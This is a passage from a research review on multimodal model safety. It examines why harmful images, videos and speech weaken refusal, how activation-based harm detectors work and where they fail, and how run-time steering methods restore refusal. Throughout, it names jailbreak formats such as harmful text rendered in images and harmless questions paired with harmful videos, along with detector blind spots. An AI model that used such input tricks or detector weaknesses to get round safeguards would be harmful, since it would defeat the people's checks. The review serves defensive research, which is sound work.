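Zhang and colleagues also looked at activations while the models answered. They fitted a refusal direction on other text and image data and scored each request by how far the activations lay along that direction. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless-looking question scored lower than a harmful typed question. In four of them, it scored higher than the harmless-looking question alone, which suggests that these models detected the harm in the video to some extent.

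The two exceptions were Qwen models, and adding the harmful video lowered their scores. The harmless-looking question alone was a poor baseline for these models, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they missed the harm. Without the video, the judge counted 91% of Qwen2-VL-7B's replies and 57% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's as refusals, probably because the models said they had no video to look at.

The scores measure movement towards refusal. They show that harmful video triggers refusal less strongly than harmful text does, which is consistent with either account.

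Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues told the models to summarise what the video showed and to take it into account before deciding whether to help. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 48.3% to 0.8%. The models had enough information to avoid harmful answers but did not use it until the instructions told them to. The test used only harmful videos, though, so a prompt that made the models refuse almost everything would have scored just as well. One model, InternVideo2.5-8B, refused 99.1% of the time.

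### Explicit and implicit requests may fail differently

For explicit requests, a failure to refuse is a better explanation than a failure to recognize the harm. The typed words are available to the backbone, stating the harm did not usually reduce harmful answers in the three older models, and even a blank image can weaken refusal. The main reason for doubt is the blurring that *VLM-GUARD* found.

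The problem this explanation addresses is also shrinking. On HADES requests with typed harm and the combined images, Wei and colleagues found harmful answer rates of 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B but only 14.9% for Qwen2-VL-7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Their three-group analysis used older models, and the internal pattern in the newer ones could be different.

For implicit requests, a weaker version of the missed-harm account fits better. The video tests show that the models often have the information they need, but they don't seem to evaluate it for harm when the typed question gives them no reason to. The weak image-trained probe and the less accurate yes-or-no judgements in Zou and colleagues' models also suggest this. Some failures occur because the picture itself is ambiguous, and these are hardly failures of recognition.

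Both accounts also treat recognition as all or nothing, which is probably too simple. A request may raise the harm signal to half its usual strength, which a probe could detect but which would be too weak to trigger refusal. Researchers could then disagree about whether the model missed the harm or recognized it and failed to refuse.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better test would measure harm recognition and refusal separately, in the same run as the model's answer. Each harmful request would appear in four forms: typed text alone, the same text with an image, a neutral question with the image, and the neutral question with a caption instead of the image. Each harmful request would also need a benign counterpart with wording, subject and image style as similar as possible. For the neutral question with an image, the harmful and benign versions could differ only in the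 object shown.

The researchers would fit one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal on typed requests, using the two token positions that Zhao and colleagues identified. They would subtract the average displacement of benign image requests, so that a simple offset could not pass for a loss of recognition. They would then examine the harmful requests that the model answered. The accounts predict different results:

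| Test on answered harmful requests | If the model missed the harm | If the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score at the end of the user's words | Close to the benign partners | Close to harmful requests that the model refuses |
| Reply when asked whether the request is harmful | Mostly "no" | Mostly "yes" |
| Effect of removing the harmfulness direction | Little change | Fewer "yes" replies and fewer warnings |

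The third test is the most informative because it checks whether the model uses the signal. It would need a random direction as a control. The yes-or-no question can only be a supporting test, since asking about harm may prompt the model to look for it, as the instructions to the video models apparently did. If the harmfulness score is high but the model answers "no", the direction is probably measuring topic or style.

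LLaVA-1.5-7B makes the comparison possible because it answers enough harmful requests of every form. Testing a newer model that rarely refuses harmful pictures, such as GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, would show whether the explanation for implicit requests still holds. People who see only the picture and the neutral question would first need to check the requests and remove any whose harm they can't identify either.

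## Can a detector read harm in images and speech from the model's activations?

Detectors can often pick out harmful requests made through images or recordings from a model's activations, even in some models that would answer those requests. But most image tests compare collections of attacks with a single collection of ordinary questions, which a detector can tell apart by style alone. On harder tests, the same detectors miss more attacks and raise many false alarms.

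### How OMNIGUARD works

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, classify requests using activations that the model computes anyway as it reads them. They start by finding the layer where an image and its caption look most alike. To cancel the similarity that any two inputs share, they subtract the average for mismatched pairs:

U = (1/N) Σ_i cos(a_i, b_i) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(a_i, b_j)

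Here a_i is the activation for caption i, b_i is the activation for its image, and N is the number of pairs. Each activation is an average over all the tokens in the input. If matching pairs have an average cosine of 0.70 and mismatched pairs have an average of 0.55, the layer's score is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15.

For images, Verma and colleagues used Molmo-7B, an open image-and-text model, and 517 examples from MM-Vet v2, a general test of image understanding. Molmo also wrote the captions. The score peaked at layer 22 of 28. For speech, they used LLaMA-Omni 8B and 636 recordings with transcripts, and the score peaked at layer 21 of 32. Because these examples come from general tests, the score identifies layers where meaning in general lines up, and harm may line up at different layers.

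They then trained a small neural network to classify that layer's activations as harmful or benign, leaving the language model unchanged. They trained the image classifier on 3,024 harmful image-and-question pairs, with the same 517 MM-Vet v2 examples as the benign class. For the speech classifier, they used a text-to-speech program to read aloud English prompts drawn from a set balanced between harmful and benign. For the text classifier, they used translations of those prompts and took the activations from a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B.

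The table compares OMNIGUARD's average accuracy with that of the best other detector in each test. The speech row covers the six sets that also had typed versions, which the other detector read.

| Input | OMNIGUARD | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Typed prompts in many languages | 86.4% | 83.2% (PolyGuard) |
| English prompts translated into other languages and codes | 84.9% | 80.3% (AegisGuard) |
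| Image with a typed question | 95.4% | 88.7% (VLMGuard) |
| Disguised rendered text | 79.7% | 74.4% (Llama Guard 3 Vision) |
| Speech | 93.1% | 85.4% (Llama Guard 3) |

VLMGuard is a different system from the one in the *VLM-GUARD* study discussed earlier. OMNIGUARD took 0.04 seconds on a set of typed prompts, while the next fastest detector took 4.85 seconds. The 0.04 seconds excludes the language model's own processing, which has to happen anyway. Verma and colleagues did not time OMNIGUARD on images or speech.

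### Detecting the dataset instead of the harm

All of OMNIGUARD's image test sets contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged every image would score 100%. OMNIGUARD doesn't flag everything, since it flagged only 0.4% of requests in one kind of disguised text. But Verma and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for ordinary images. Their benign training examples all came from a single collection, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that collection and treat most other images as harmful.

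A detector can separate jailbreak attacks from benign requests almost perfectly in some tests without any information about what makes a request harmful. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector fitted on 414 benign MM-Vet v2 examples and no harmful ones. It measured how far a new request's activation in LLaVA lay from those of the benign examples, and its AUROC against three collections of attacks was 0.994. The same method reached 0.977 using FLAVA, a separate image-and-text model, instead of LLaVA's activations.

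Hua and colleagues tested JailDAM, an existing detector that also learns only from benign examples, on benign questions from unfamiliar sources, including questions about medical images. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, fell from 95% to 57%.

OMNIGUARD's speech results are less vulnerable to this problem because its harmful and benign training prompts came from the same dataset and went through the same text-to-speech program. One speech test set, built from online comments, also includes benign examples. OMNIGUARD had its lowest speech accuracy there, 82.0%, compared with 93.2% for the text classifier on the typed versions.

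### How HiddenDetect works

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) score a request by how strongly its activations point towards certain words. They collected words that models often use when refusing harmful image requests, then added related words that scored highly when they converted the activations into vocabulary scores. The final list of 20 words and word fragments includes apologies such as "sorry" and descriptions of danger such as "illegal" and "deadly", so the score mixes signs of refusal with signs of recognising harm.

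For layer l, the score is

F_l = cos(h_l W, r),

where h_l is the activation at the last input token, W is the matrix that converts an activation into a score for each vocabulary word, and r has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word. To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six unsafe and six safe prompts through the model and computed

D_l = average F_l for unsafe prompts − average F_l for safe prompts.

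They kept all layers from the first to the last one where D_l exceeded its value at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, these were layers 16 to 29, numbered from 0. A request's overall score is the area under the curve of F_l across these layers, and a request that scores above a chosen threshold counts as unsafe.

The table shows HiddenDetect's AUROC in the original tests. The MM-SafetyBench set also includes some text-based attacks.

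| Model | FigStep requests, typed | FigStep requests, in images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

The choice of layers strongly affects detection. In a separate comparison on FigStep images, the AUROC was 0.830 with the selected layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, with the selected layers excluded. But the unsafe prompts used to choose the layers included examples in the same formats as FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, which gave the selection rule an advantage on both tests.

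Later tests gave lower scores. Hua and colleagues applied HiddenDetect to LLaVA, using the same layers and benign examples from MM-Vet v2, and got AUROCs of 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.577 on FigStep. The benign examples may explain some of the difference. The layer rule also allows different choices. Hua and colleagues used layers 22 to 26 for Qwen2.5-VL, while *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) used only layer 24.

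### Why these detectors beat a text-trained probe

Zou and colleagues' caption-trained probe lost about 30 points of accuracy when it was applied to images, which seems hard to square with these results. The studies differ in almost every respect:

| Detector | Model | Activations used | Fitted on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption-trained probe | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B | Last token, middle layers | About 250 requests with captions | About 60% accuracy on images |
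| Image-trained probe | Same | Same | About 250 requests with images | About 65% accuracy on images |
| OMNIGUARD | Molmo-7B | All tokens, layer 22 | 3,541 image-and-text pairs | Flagged 95% of harmful image requests |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Last token, layers 16–29 | A word list and 12 prompts | AUROC of 0.58 to 0.997 on image attacks |
| KCD | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Last token, layer 16 | About 2,000 text and image requests | 92% accuracy on mixed requests |

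KCD, Hua and colleagues' own detector, compresses each activation with a trained network, then compares the request's distance to its 50th-nearest benign example with its distance to its 50th-nearest harmful one.

Part of the gap comes from the measure, since AUROC does not depend on where the decision boundary is set. By the earlier estimate from Zou and colleagues' figures, harmful and benign image requests are 1.12 standard deviations apart on the caption-trained probe's scale, which, under the same assumptions, would give an AUROC of about 0.79 on images. In Hua and colleagues' tests, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.80 on Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.80 and 0.90 on LLaVA, so the two methods may perform more similarly than their headline figures suggest.

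Training on images cannot be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues' image-trained probe also did badly. That probe was trained on few examples, worked on older models, and was linear, which made it less flexible than KCD or OMNIGUARD's network. The test sets could matter too, although Zou and colleagues' mix of sources should have made their task easier. Running KCD on LLaVA-1.5 with Zou and colleagues' data would separate the effect of the detector from the effects of the model and the test set.

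KCD's result is the best evidence that recent models carry a real harm signal for images. Its test mixes typed and image requests from many sources, half of them harmful and half benign. Classifiers using FLAVA reached only 60% to 62% accuracy on it, slightly better than chance, so KCD must have used information in LLaVA's activations that a general image-and-text model does not provide.

### Is the signal the same one that text uses?

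OMNIGUARD starts from layers where text and images align, but it does not test whether a classifier trained on typed requests can detect harm in images without retraining. Verma and colleagues trained the image classifier on image requests and the speech classifier on speech. They ran a similar test across languages, where the classifier reached 81.9% on languages left out of its training.

A different system with the same name, *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), is a separate guard model. It was made by fine-tuning copies of Qwen2.5-Omni on more than 210,000 examples. The guard reads the request itself, not the protected model's activations. It labels the request safe or unsafe and writes an explanation, which adds delay. When Zhu and colleagues left one type of input out of training, the guard averaged 81.2% accuracy on that type, compared with 84.1% on types it had trained on.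 Its training therefore carried over well between types of input. But the starting model already classified 69% of images correctly, so some of this ability came from before the fine-tuning.

HiddenDetect uses the same word list for typed and image requests, which suggests that the model handles the two somewhat alike, though perhaps only in how it words a refusal.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) describes a detector that compares a request with its nearest neighbours in a pooled set of text and images, then averages the result over a range of layers. For Gemma-3-4B, the best range was layers 0 to 16 for text and 17 to 33 for images. For Phi-3.5, the best ranges were 0 to 15 and 8 to 15. These results are only weak evidence of separate signals for text and images, because several ranges may have performed almost equally well, but they don't support a single shared layer either.

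### False alarms and unfamiliar attacks

On Hua and colleagues' harder test, HiddenDetect caught 79.9% of harmful requests in LLaVA and wrongly flagged 16.8% of benign ones. In Qwen2.5-VL it caught 85.4% and wrongly flagged 37.3%. KCD wrongly flagged 10.1% of benign requests at its best layer in LLaVA and about 18% in Qwen2.5-VL. Most real requests are harmless, so these rates would produce many false alarms in practice. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, HiddenDetect would wrongly flag about 210 benign requests in LLaVA for each harmful one it caught.

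A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but can make a detector miss attacks. Azov and colleagues set each threshold to allow at most 0.1% false alarms on a validation set. At that setting, HiddenDetect raised no false alarms on test images but missed every FigStep attack. KCD still caught them in Gemma-3, but its false-alarm rate on new benign images rose to 34%. Azov and colleagues' own detector caught all 646 image attacks in Phi-3.5 with an 11% false-alarm rate, but missed every FigStep attack in SmolVLM2, a smaller model.

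Detectors for typed requests have similar problems. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, and that probes flag 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set the threshold on benign prompts containing alarming words. The linear probe then flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the models themselves refused only 4% of them.

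Results on unfamiliar attacks are mixed. Hua and colleagues trained on two families of attack from one collection and tested on a third, and KCD performed well overall. But it failed on conversations that become harmful over several turns until the researchers added five to ten examples. OMNIGUARD's text classifier was near chance on harmful requests disguised as computer code, then approached 100% after fewer than five examples. The activations evidently contained the information needed to detect these attacks, but the classifiers' original boundaries missed them. A developer could quickly train a classifier to detect a new attack, but would have to notice the attack first.

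### When the detector sees harm and the model answers

LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to most spoken harmful requests in Peng and colleagues' tests, but OMNIGUARD could still detect harm from the model's activations. Using layer 21, it correctly flagged between 90% and 99% of requests in the speech sets that contain only harmful ones. Information about harm is evidently present in the middle of the backbone, so the failure to refuse probably arises later. Alternatively, the information may stay spread across the recording's tokens and never reach the last one, where the reply begins. OMNIGUARD would still detect it because it averages over all the tokens.

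*AEGIS* (2026) trained probes on the last input token to separate harmful audio requests that had drawn unsafe answers from benign requests that had drawn safe ones. The probes worked better in the middle and deep layers. The probability of opening with a refusal, estimated from each layer as the model wrote its reply, stayed near zero. A trained probe could therefore catch requests that a detector based on refusal words would miss. HiddenDetect's word list might do better than refusal openings alone, because it also contains words about danger.

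Even an easily detected signal may not affect the reply, as Foo and Lee's ablations showed for speech. Jiang and colleagues tried a cruder intervention on LLaVA-1.6, increasing the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 10%. Refusals rose from 33 to 47 on a set of harmless questions with alarming words, each sent with a harmless image. This suggests these layers influence refusal, but Jiang and colleagues did not report the effect of increasing the weights of other layers.

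## Can correcting activations at run time restore refusal for images and speech?

Several groups have partly restored refusal of harmful images, videos and recordings by changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The largest gains exceed 50 percentage points, but gains vary widely between models and kinds of input. Researchers have tested for harmful answers more thoroughly than for needless refusals.

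The methods differ in what their designers think has gone wrong. ShiftDC and JRS-Rem remove the part of the activation shift that makes the model more likely to answer. ReGap moves a request's representation back towards the region that typed text occupies. MARS, OmniSteer and SARSteer strengthen refusal along a direction taken from typed text or shared by all kinds of input. Dynamic Token Reweighting reduces the influence of the image's vectors.

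### Removing the push towards an answer

Zou and colleagues built ShiftDC on their finding that images move harmful requests towards benign text. The model first writes a caption for the image, then reads the request again with the caption in the image's place. This gives two activations at each layer, h(image) and h(caption), and their difference is the shift m. If s is the direction from harmful captioned requests to benign ones, the corrected activation is

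h′ = h(image) − [(m · s) / ‖s‖²] s.

Taking the dot product with s shows what this does:

h′ · s = h(image) · s − m · s = h(caption) · s.

The corrected activation has the caption's value along s and keeps the rest of the image's activation. In the earlier two-number example, a harmful image sat at (1.6, 3) under shrinkage, and its caption would sit at (4, 0). ShiftDC would move the image to (4, 3), which a text-trained probe labels harmful. The first number would also become 4 under an offset or a change of direction, because it always comes from the caption. ShiftDC can therefore work under all three geometries, so its success does not show which is right.

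It also means that ShiftDC depends on the caption. Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC with two other defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B. One gives the model the caption instead of the image, and the other adds a typed instruction to check the image for harm. The table shows average attack success rates over the eight MM-SafetyBench categories with clearly harmful content.

| Form of the request | No repair | Caption only | Defensive prompt | ShiftDC |
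|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 18% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Harmful words drawn in an image | 53% | 13% | 13% | 10% |
| Both | 53% | 19% | 13% | 10% |

Captions alone stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded, so they probably account for much of ShiftDC's gain too. With ShiftDC, however, the model still receives the image. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 30.5 with no defense, 30.4 with ShiftDC, 27.2 with the defensive prompt and 25.4 with captions alone. Zou and colleagues found that the defensive prompt moved activations towards the harmful side in most layers, for safe and unsafe requests alike.

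The results look much weaker over all 13 categories. For images combining a picture with words, attack success fell only from 70.5% to 43.6%. The five remaining categories cover subjects such as legal opinions and health advice, where LLaVA-1.5-7B answered between 82% and 97% of the typed questions. ShiftDC left attack success there between 93% and 99%, because the text backbone had little refusal to restore.

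The choice of layers also affects the results. On LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, correction worked best when it started in the middle layers and worst when it covered every layer. Correcting only the last ten layers also left attack success high.

JRS-Rem, the repair from *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, removes the image's shift along the jailbreak direction d, which runs from refused harmful requests to answered ones. With T for the typed words, the correction is

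h′ = h(image, T) − [(h(image, T) − h(T)) · d] d.

The same algebra gives h′ · d = h(T) · d, so the corrected activation has the same component along d as the activation for the typed words alone. The model has to process the typed words separately but doesn't have to write a caption.

This makes sense when the typed words state the harm, since the model usually refuses those words on their own. A neutral question such as "how do I make this?" contains nothing to refuse. If a harmful picture had moved the request towards refusal, the formula, taken literally, would undo that movement and make a harmful answer more likely. Wei and colleagues report that JRS-Rem made three models safer on seven datasets, which included neutral questions with harmful images, and preserved performance on three tests of ordinary ability. The images in their implicit requests combined pictures with drawn keywords,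 so the result is weaker evidence about pictures without words.

### Subtracting drift when the model moves back towards refusal

Guo and colleagues instead keep the shift's component along the refused-minus-answered direction r and subtract the rest, the drift direction g. They designed ReGap to set the correction strength separately for each request, because strong fixed corrections had damaged the models' general abilities.

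ReGap starts with a trial. The model reads the request once unchanged, giving the activation h₀, and once with 0.1 g subtracted at the earlier layers, giving h̃. At one layer in the middle or later part of the model, the self-rectification score is

S(x) = (h̃(x) − h₀(x)) · r / ‖r‖.

The score measures how far the trial moved the request along the refusal direction. Guo and colleagues call this movement self-rectification because the model's own later layers produce it. ReGap then applies

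h′ = h − α(x) g, where α(x) = λ₁ if S(x) > τ, and λ₂ otherwise,

with λ₁ larger than λ₂. For image-and-text requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, λ₁ is 0.30, λ₂ is 0.15 and the threshold τ is −0.34. The correction applies only while the model reads the request, not while it writes the reply.

All nine published thresholds are negative, ranging from −0.14 to −8.01. This is surprising, since a request can pass a negative threshold without moving towards refusal at all. In MiniCPM-o-4.5 with audio and text, 99% of harmful requests scored above the threshold of −8.01 and every benign request scored below it, so each benign one moved away from refusal by at least 8 units. In that setting, the score may separate requests by how little they move away from refusal rather than by how far they recover. Guo and colleagues illustrate the recovery layer by layer only in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

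The score also works as a harm detector, separating harmful from benign requests with 92% to 100% accuracy across the nine combinations of model and input type. This accuracy makes ReGap selective, but the harmful requests came from Omni-SafetyBench and the benign ones from OmniInstruct. Guo and colleagues converted the benign requests into the same input formats, but the two sets still differed in subject and phrasing, as in many of the detector tests described earlier.

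The published settings for MiniCPM-o-4.5 with audio and text, λ₁ = 0.00 and λ₂ = −0.10, are hard to reconcile with the results. With those values, ReGap would leave almost all harmful requests of this type unchanged and add drift to the benign ones, yet attack success fell from 35.2% to 16.6%. Either the listed values differ from the ones used in the test, or something other than drift subtraction caused the improvement.

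### Adding refusal learned from text

MARS, the method in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, needs no harmful images at all. Its direction is the average activation for harmful typed requests that the model refused minus the average for harmless ones that it answered, scaled to length one. The simplest way to use such a direction d̂ is to amplify whatever part of an activation already lies along it:

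h′ = h + α (h · d̂) d̂.

This repair made models refuse harmful images more often, but it could also make them refuse nearly everything. When it was applied at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B with α set to 1, the model refused 96.4% of safe images, up from 0.1% without it. Image activations were shifted along the refusal direction whether or not the image was safe, and this shift had no visible effect on refusals until the repair amplified it.

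MARS removes the displacement by re-centring. It computes the average activation μ for 128 images of random plain colours, which share the general effect of being an image but show nothing, and subtracts it. As few as eight images gave almost the same results. The rest of the method simplifies to a short rule:

h′ = h + R d̂ if (h − μ) · d̂ > 0, and h′ = h otherwise.

Here R is the distance from the re-centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for refused typed requests and one for answered ones. The rule treats an input as unsafe if it lies further towards refusal than the average plain-coloured image. The size of the push doesn't depend on how far past that point the input lies, so a safe photograph that barely crosses it still gets a full push.

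The table shows the effect on five models. For the image columns, the models captioned 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images. MMMU-Pro is an exam-style test of image understanding.

| Model | Unsafe images refused | Safe images refused | Harmful videos refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% | – | 26.5% → 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
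| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

The video results are a more useful measure of safety because each harmful video came with a harmless-looking question that asked for help with what the video showed. Captioning an unsafe image may be acceptable, since a content moderator could need the description.

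InternVL3.5 refused one safe image in ten but still answered most harmful videos. Qwen3.5 refused almost no safe images, but it lost 11 points on MMMU-Pro and fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on the easier MMMU. The paper describes this as modest over-refusal, but the captioning test would not have revealed these lower scores.

Re-centring is essential in some models. Without it, MARS made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of safe images and InternVL3.5 refuse 63.9%. However, re-centring also reduced Molmo2's refusals of unsafe images from 97.1% to 68.1%. MARS also depends on steering a single layer, which it chooses using typed text alone. When the researchers steered every layer instead, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused fewer than 1% of unsafe images, and InternVL3.5's MMMU-Pro accuracy fell by half.

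MARS also helped LLaVA-1.5-13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 typed requests that the researchers used to find the direction. The direction from those 33 refusals still raised the model's refusal rate by 32 points on HADES and 28 points on unsafe images. MARS has no published test on audio.

OmniSteer, which Wang and colleagues designed for split requests, addresses the shorter harm direction that they found in Qwen2.5-Omni. They combined the directions fitted on different kinds of input using singular value decomposition, a method that finds the main axes shared by a set of vectors. The result is one refusal direction common to all of them. Small trained adapters then decide how strongly to add it for each request, so that

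h′ = h + α(x) v,

where v is the common direction and α(x) is the strength. Average refusal of harmful requests rose from 69.9% to 91.2%, which is about 70% of the missing refusals.

To shift the activations of harmful requests more than those of benign ones, the adapters must learn some difference between the two groups, so they act partly as harm detectors. An adapter that learned the style of its training examples could fail on unfamiliar requests, like the detectors that learned to recognize a dataset instead of harm.

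For speech, Lin and colleagues' SARSteer derives its steering direction from a typed refusal sentence, because steering with directions fitted on spoken requests had usually made harmful answers more common. It removes the parts of that direction that overlap with the activations of harmless speech, so that steering disturbs ordinary spoken requests less. MARS also uses text to obtain refusal, but it moves the image's activation to fit the text direction, whereas SARSteer changes the direction to fit speech.

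### Turning down the image

*Dynamic Token Reweighting* attributes the problem to too much influence from the image. Some image vectors may do more than others to move a harmful request towards the harmless side. For each request, the method searches for weights on the image vectors that reverse this movement along its harmful-to-harmless direction while keeping the model's other processing close to normal. The model doesn't have to write a caption, but the search adds computation to each request.

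Reducing the weight of the image vectors fits the blank-image results well, because a blank image can weaken refusal and has no content to lose. It is less clearly a remedy when a photograph contains the only evidence of harm. Turning down the vectors that show a bomb might weaken the push towards an answer, but it might also hide the bomb. The model would then be less likely to refuse and less able to give a useful harmful answer. Distinguishing this from a restored refusal would require a judge that checks whether the model understood the request.

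### ShiftDC, ReGap and plain steering on the same models

Most of these repairs have been tested on different models and attacks, but Guo and colleagues compared three of them under the same conditions: ReGap, ShiftDC and plain refusal steering, which adds r itself at every layer. Their version of ShiftDC removes the shift along their own refused-minus-answered direction, whereas Zou and colleagues' original used the harmful-to-benign direction.

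The first four number columns show attack success rates, where lower is better, and the last two show accuracy on ordinary questions. MMAU is a test of audio understanding.

| Model and repair | Images | Audio | Video | MM-SafetyBench | MMMU-Pro | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1% | 56.6% | 65.6% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| with ShiftDC | 53.0% | 1.0% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 25.2% | 3.2% |
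| with plain steering | 3.5% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1.8% | 9.2% | – |
| with ReGap | 17.1% | 8.9% | 34.0% | 14.2% | 25.4% | 66.8% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4% | 57.6% | 72.6% | 69.8% | 43.4% | 76.2% |
| with ShiftDC | 70.7% | 2.2% | 76.4% | 57.6% | 42.5% | 29.2% |
| with plain steering | 6.5% | 11.6% | 36.6% | 23.6% | 16.2% | – |
| with ReGap | 30.6% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 65.4% | 45.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8% | 20.8% | 74.4% | 58.1% | 50.0% | 77.6% |
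| with ShiftDC | 54.1% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 26.9% | 40.4% | 71.2% |
| with plain steering | 49.8% | 2.6% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 25.6% | – |
| with ReGap | 48.5% | 8.8% | 12.0% | 36.3% | 50.6% | 76.8% |

The table leaves out MMAU scores for plain steering because the published ones probably contain a copying error. They are identical to its scores on a different test, OmniBench, for all three models.

Plain steering usually produced the fewest harmful answers, but it cut MMMU-Pro accuracy by about half or more. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy fell to 9.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve on questions with ten options, so its low attack success rates are weak evidence that it could still tell harmful requests from benign ones.

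ShiftDC looks best on audio in the two smaller models, where it lowered attack success to 1.0% and 2.2%. But it also cut Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on MMAU's harmless audio questions from 66.0% to 3.2%. Guo and colleagues attribute such losses to unstable or meaningless replies. Their Omni-SafetyBench score excludes replies that show no understanding of the request, so the 1.0% could be based on only a few replies.

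Needless refusal may also explain part of the loss. On AudioJailBench, another set of harmful recordings, Guo and colleagues count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, so meaningless replies should raise the attack success rate. With ShiftDC, however, the rate fell from 49.6% to 22.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and from 45.6% to 6.6% in MiniCPM-o-4.5. Unless the judge mistook garbled replies for refusals, both models were refusing most harmful audio, and they may have been refusing much harmless audio too.

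ReGap kept general ability almost unchanged on every test and worked far better than ShiftDC on images in the two smaller models. It was weakest on unfamiliar data in MiniCPM-o-4.5, where it reduced attack success on MM-SafetyBench only from 69.8% to 65.4%. In the same model, it cut attack success on Omni-SafetyBench images from 86.4% to 30.6%. Guo and colleagues estimated the drift from other requests in Omni-SafetyBench, so the correction may be partly specific to that benchmark's image formats. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, attack success on MM-SafetyBench was lower with ShiftDC (26.9%) than with ReGap (36.3%), and the two methods were close on images.

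The single drift direction may also limit ReGap. Guo and colleagues average the shift over images, audio, video and mixtures of them, although each kind of input has its own typical range of drift. They suggest that separate directions could improve both safety and general ability.

### What a successful correction proves about the cause

A repair that adds refusal shows that the model can still refuse, but not that a weak refusal signal caused the original failure, because a strong enough intervention can make a model refuse harmless requests too, as plain steering shows most clearly.

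ReGap provides better evidence because its correction is at right angles to r. At the layer where the subtraction happens,

(h − αg) · r = h · r,

so the correction adds no refusal along that direction. If the request moves towards refusal later, the model's own layers must have turned the reduced drift into refusal.

This argument is incomplete because the refusal direction changes from layer to layer, so a vector at right angles to it at one layer may not be at the next. If the refusal directions at the two layers had a cosine of 0.95, up to 31% of the vector's length could lie along the new one. Subtracting the same vector from every request could then add some refusal directly. But that would not explain why harmful requests in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B moved further than benign ones.

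The other gap is that Guo and colleagues estimated the drift only from harmful requests. Models refuse these more often as text than as images, so the difference between the two averages partly reflects whether the model refused or answered. Removing the part along r removes one direction that affects refusal, but text models have more than one. Estimating the drift from matched harmless requests would help close this gap, because the model answers both versions of those. If that correction also restored refusal, the case for drift as a cause would be much stronger.

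Even then, self-rectification would provide more evidence about refusal than about recognising harm, because r compares only harmful requests. Guo and colleagues describe the model as recovering its ability to recognise and refuse harm, but their evidence better supports the claim about refusal.

In the MARS results, subtracting one average from every image's activations cut Molmo2's refusals of safe images from 99.2% to 7.3%, while the model still refused most unsafe ones. This could only work if the images shared a large offset. Safe and unsafe images must also have differed along the direction learned from text, which rules out a complete change of direction in that model. MARS missed about a third of unsafe images in Molmo2 and more than half in Gemma 3, and shrinkage may account for some of these misses.

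### Needless refusals, delay and informed attackers

Only MARS reports a direct count of refusals on harmless images, and only for captioning. Zou and colleagues instead asked models whether harmless requests were harmful, which shows how a model classifies a request but not whether it answers. Guo and colleagues used exam questions, which rarely look dangerous, and left measuring false refusals to later work. A better test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife with a question about sharpening it.

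The extra computation ranges from almost nothing to a full additional reply. MARS adds only a few vector operations per request because it calculates its average and direction in advance. ShiftDC has the model write a caption and then read the request with that caption before it can reply. ReGap adds two partial readings of the request, each stopping at the layer where it measures the score. With ReGap, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B took 26% longer per request, MiniCPM-o-4.5 took about the same time, and Qwen3-Omni-30B took 36% less, probably because refusals are shorter than answers. All three models generated text 4% to 11% more slowly.

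All of these methods need access to the model's activations. A developer can apply them to its own system, and anyone can apply them to an open model, but a customer who uses a closed model through an online service cannot.

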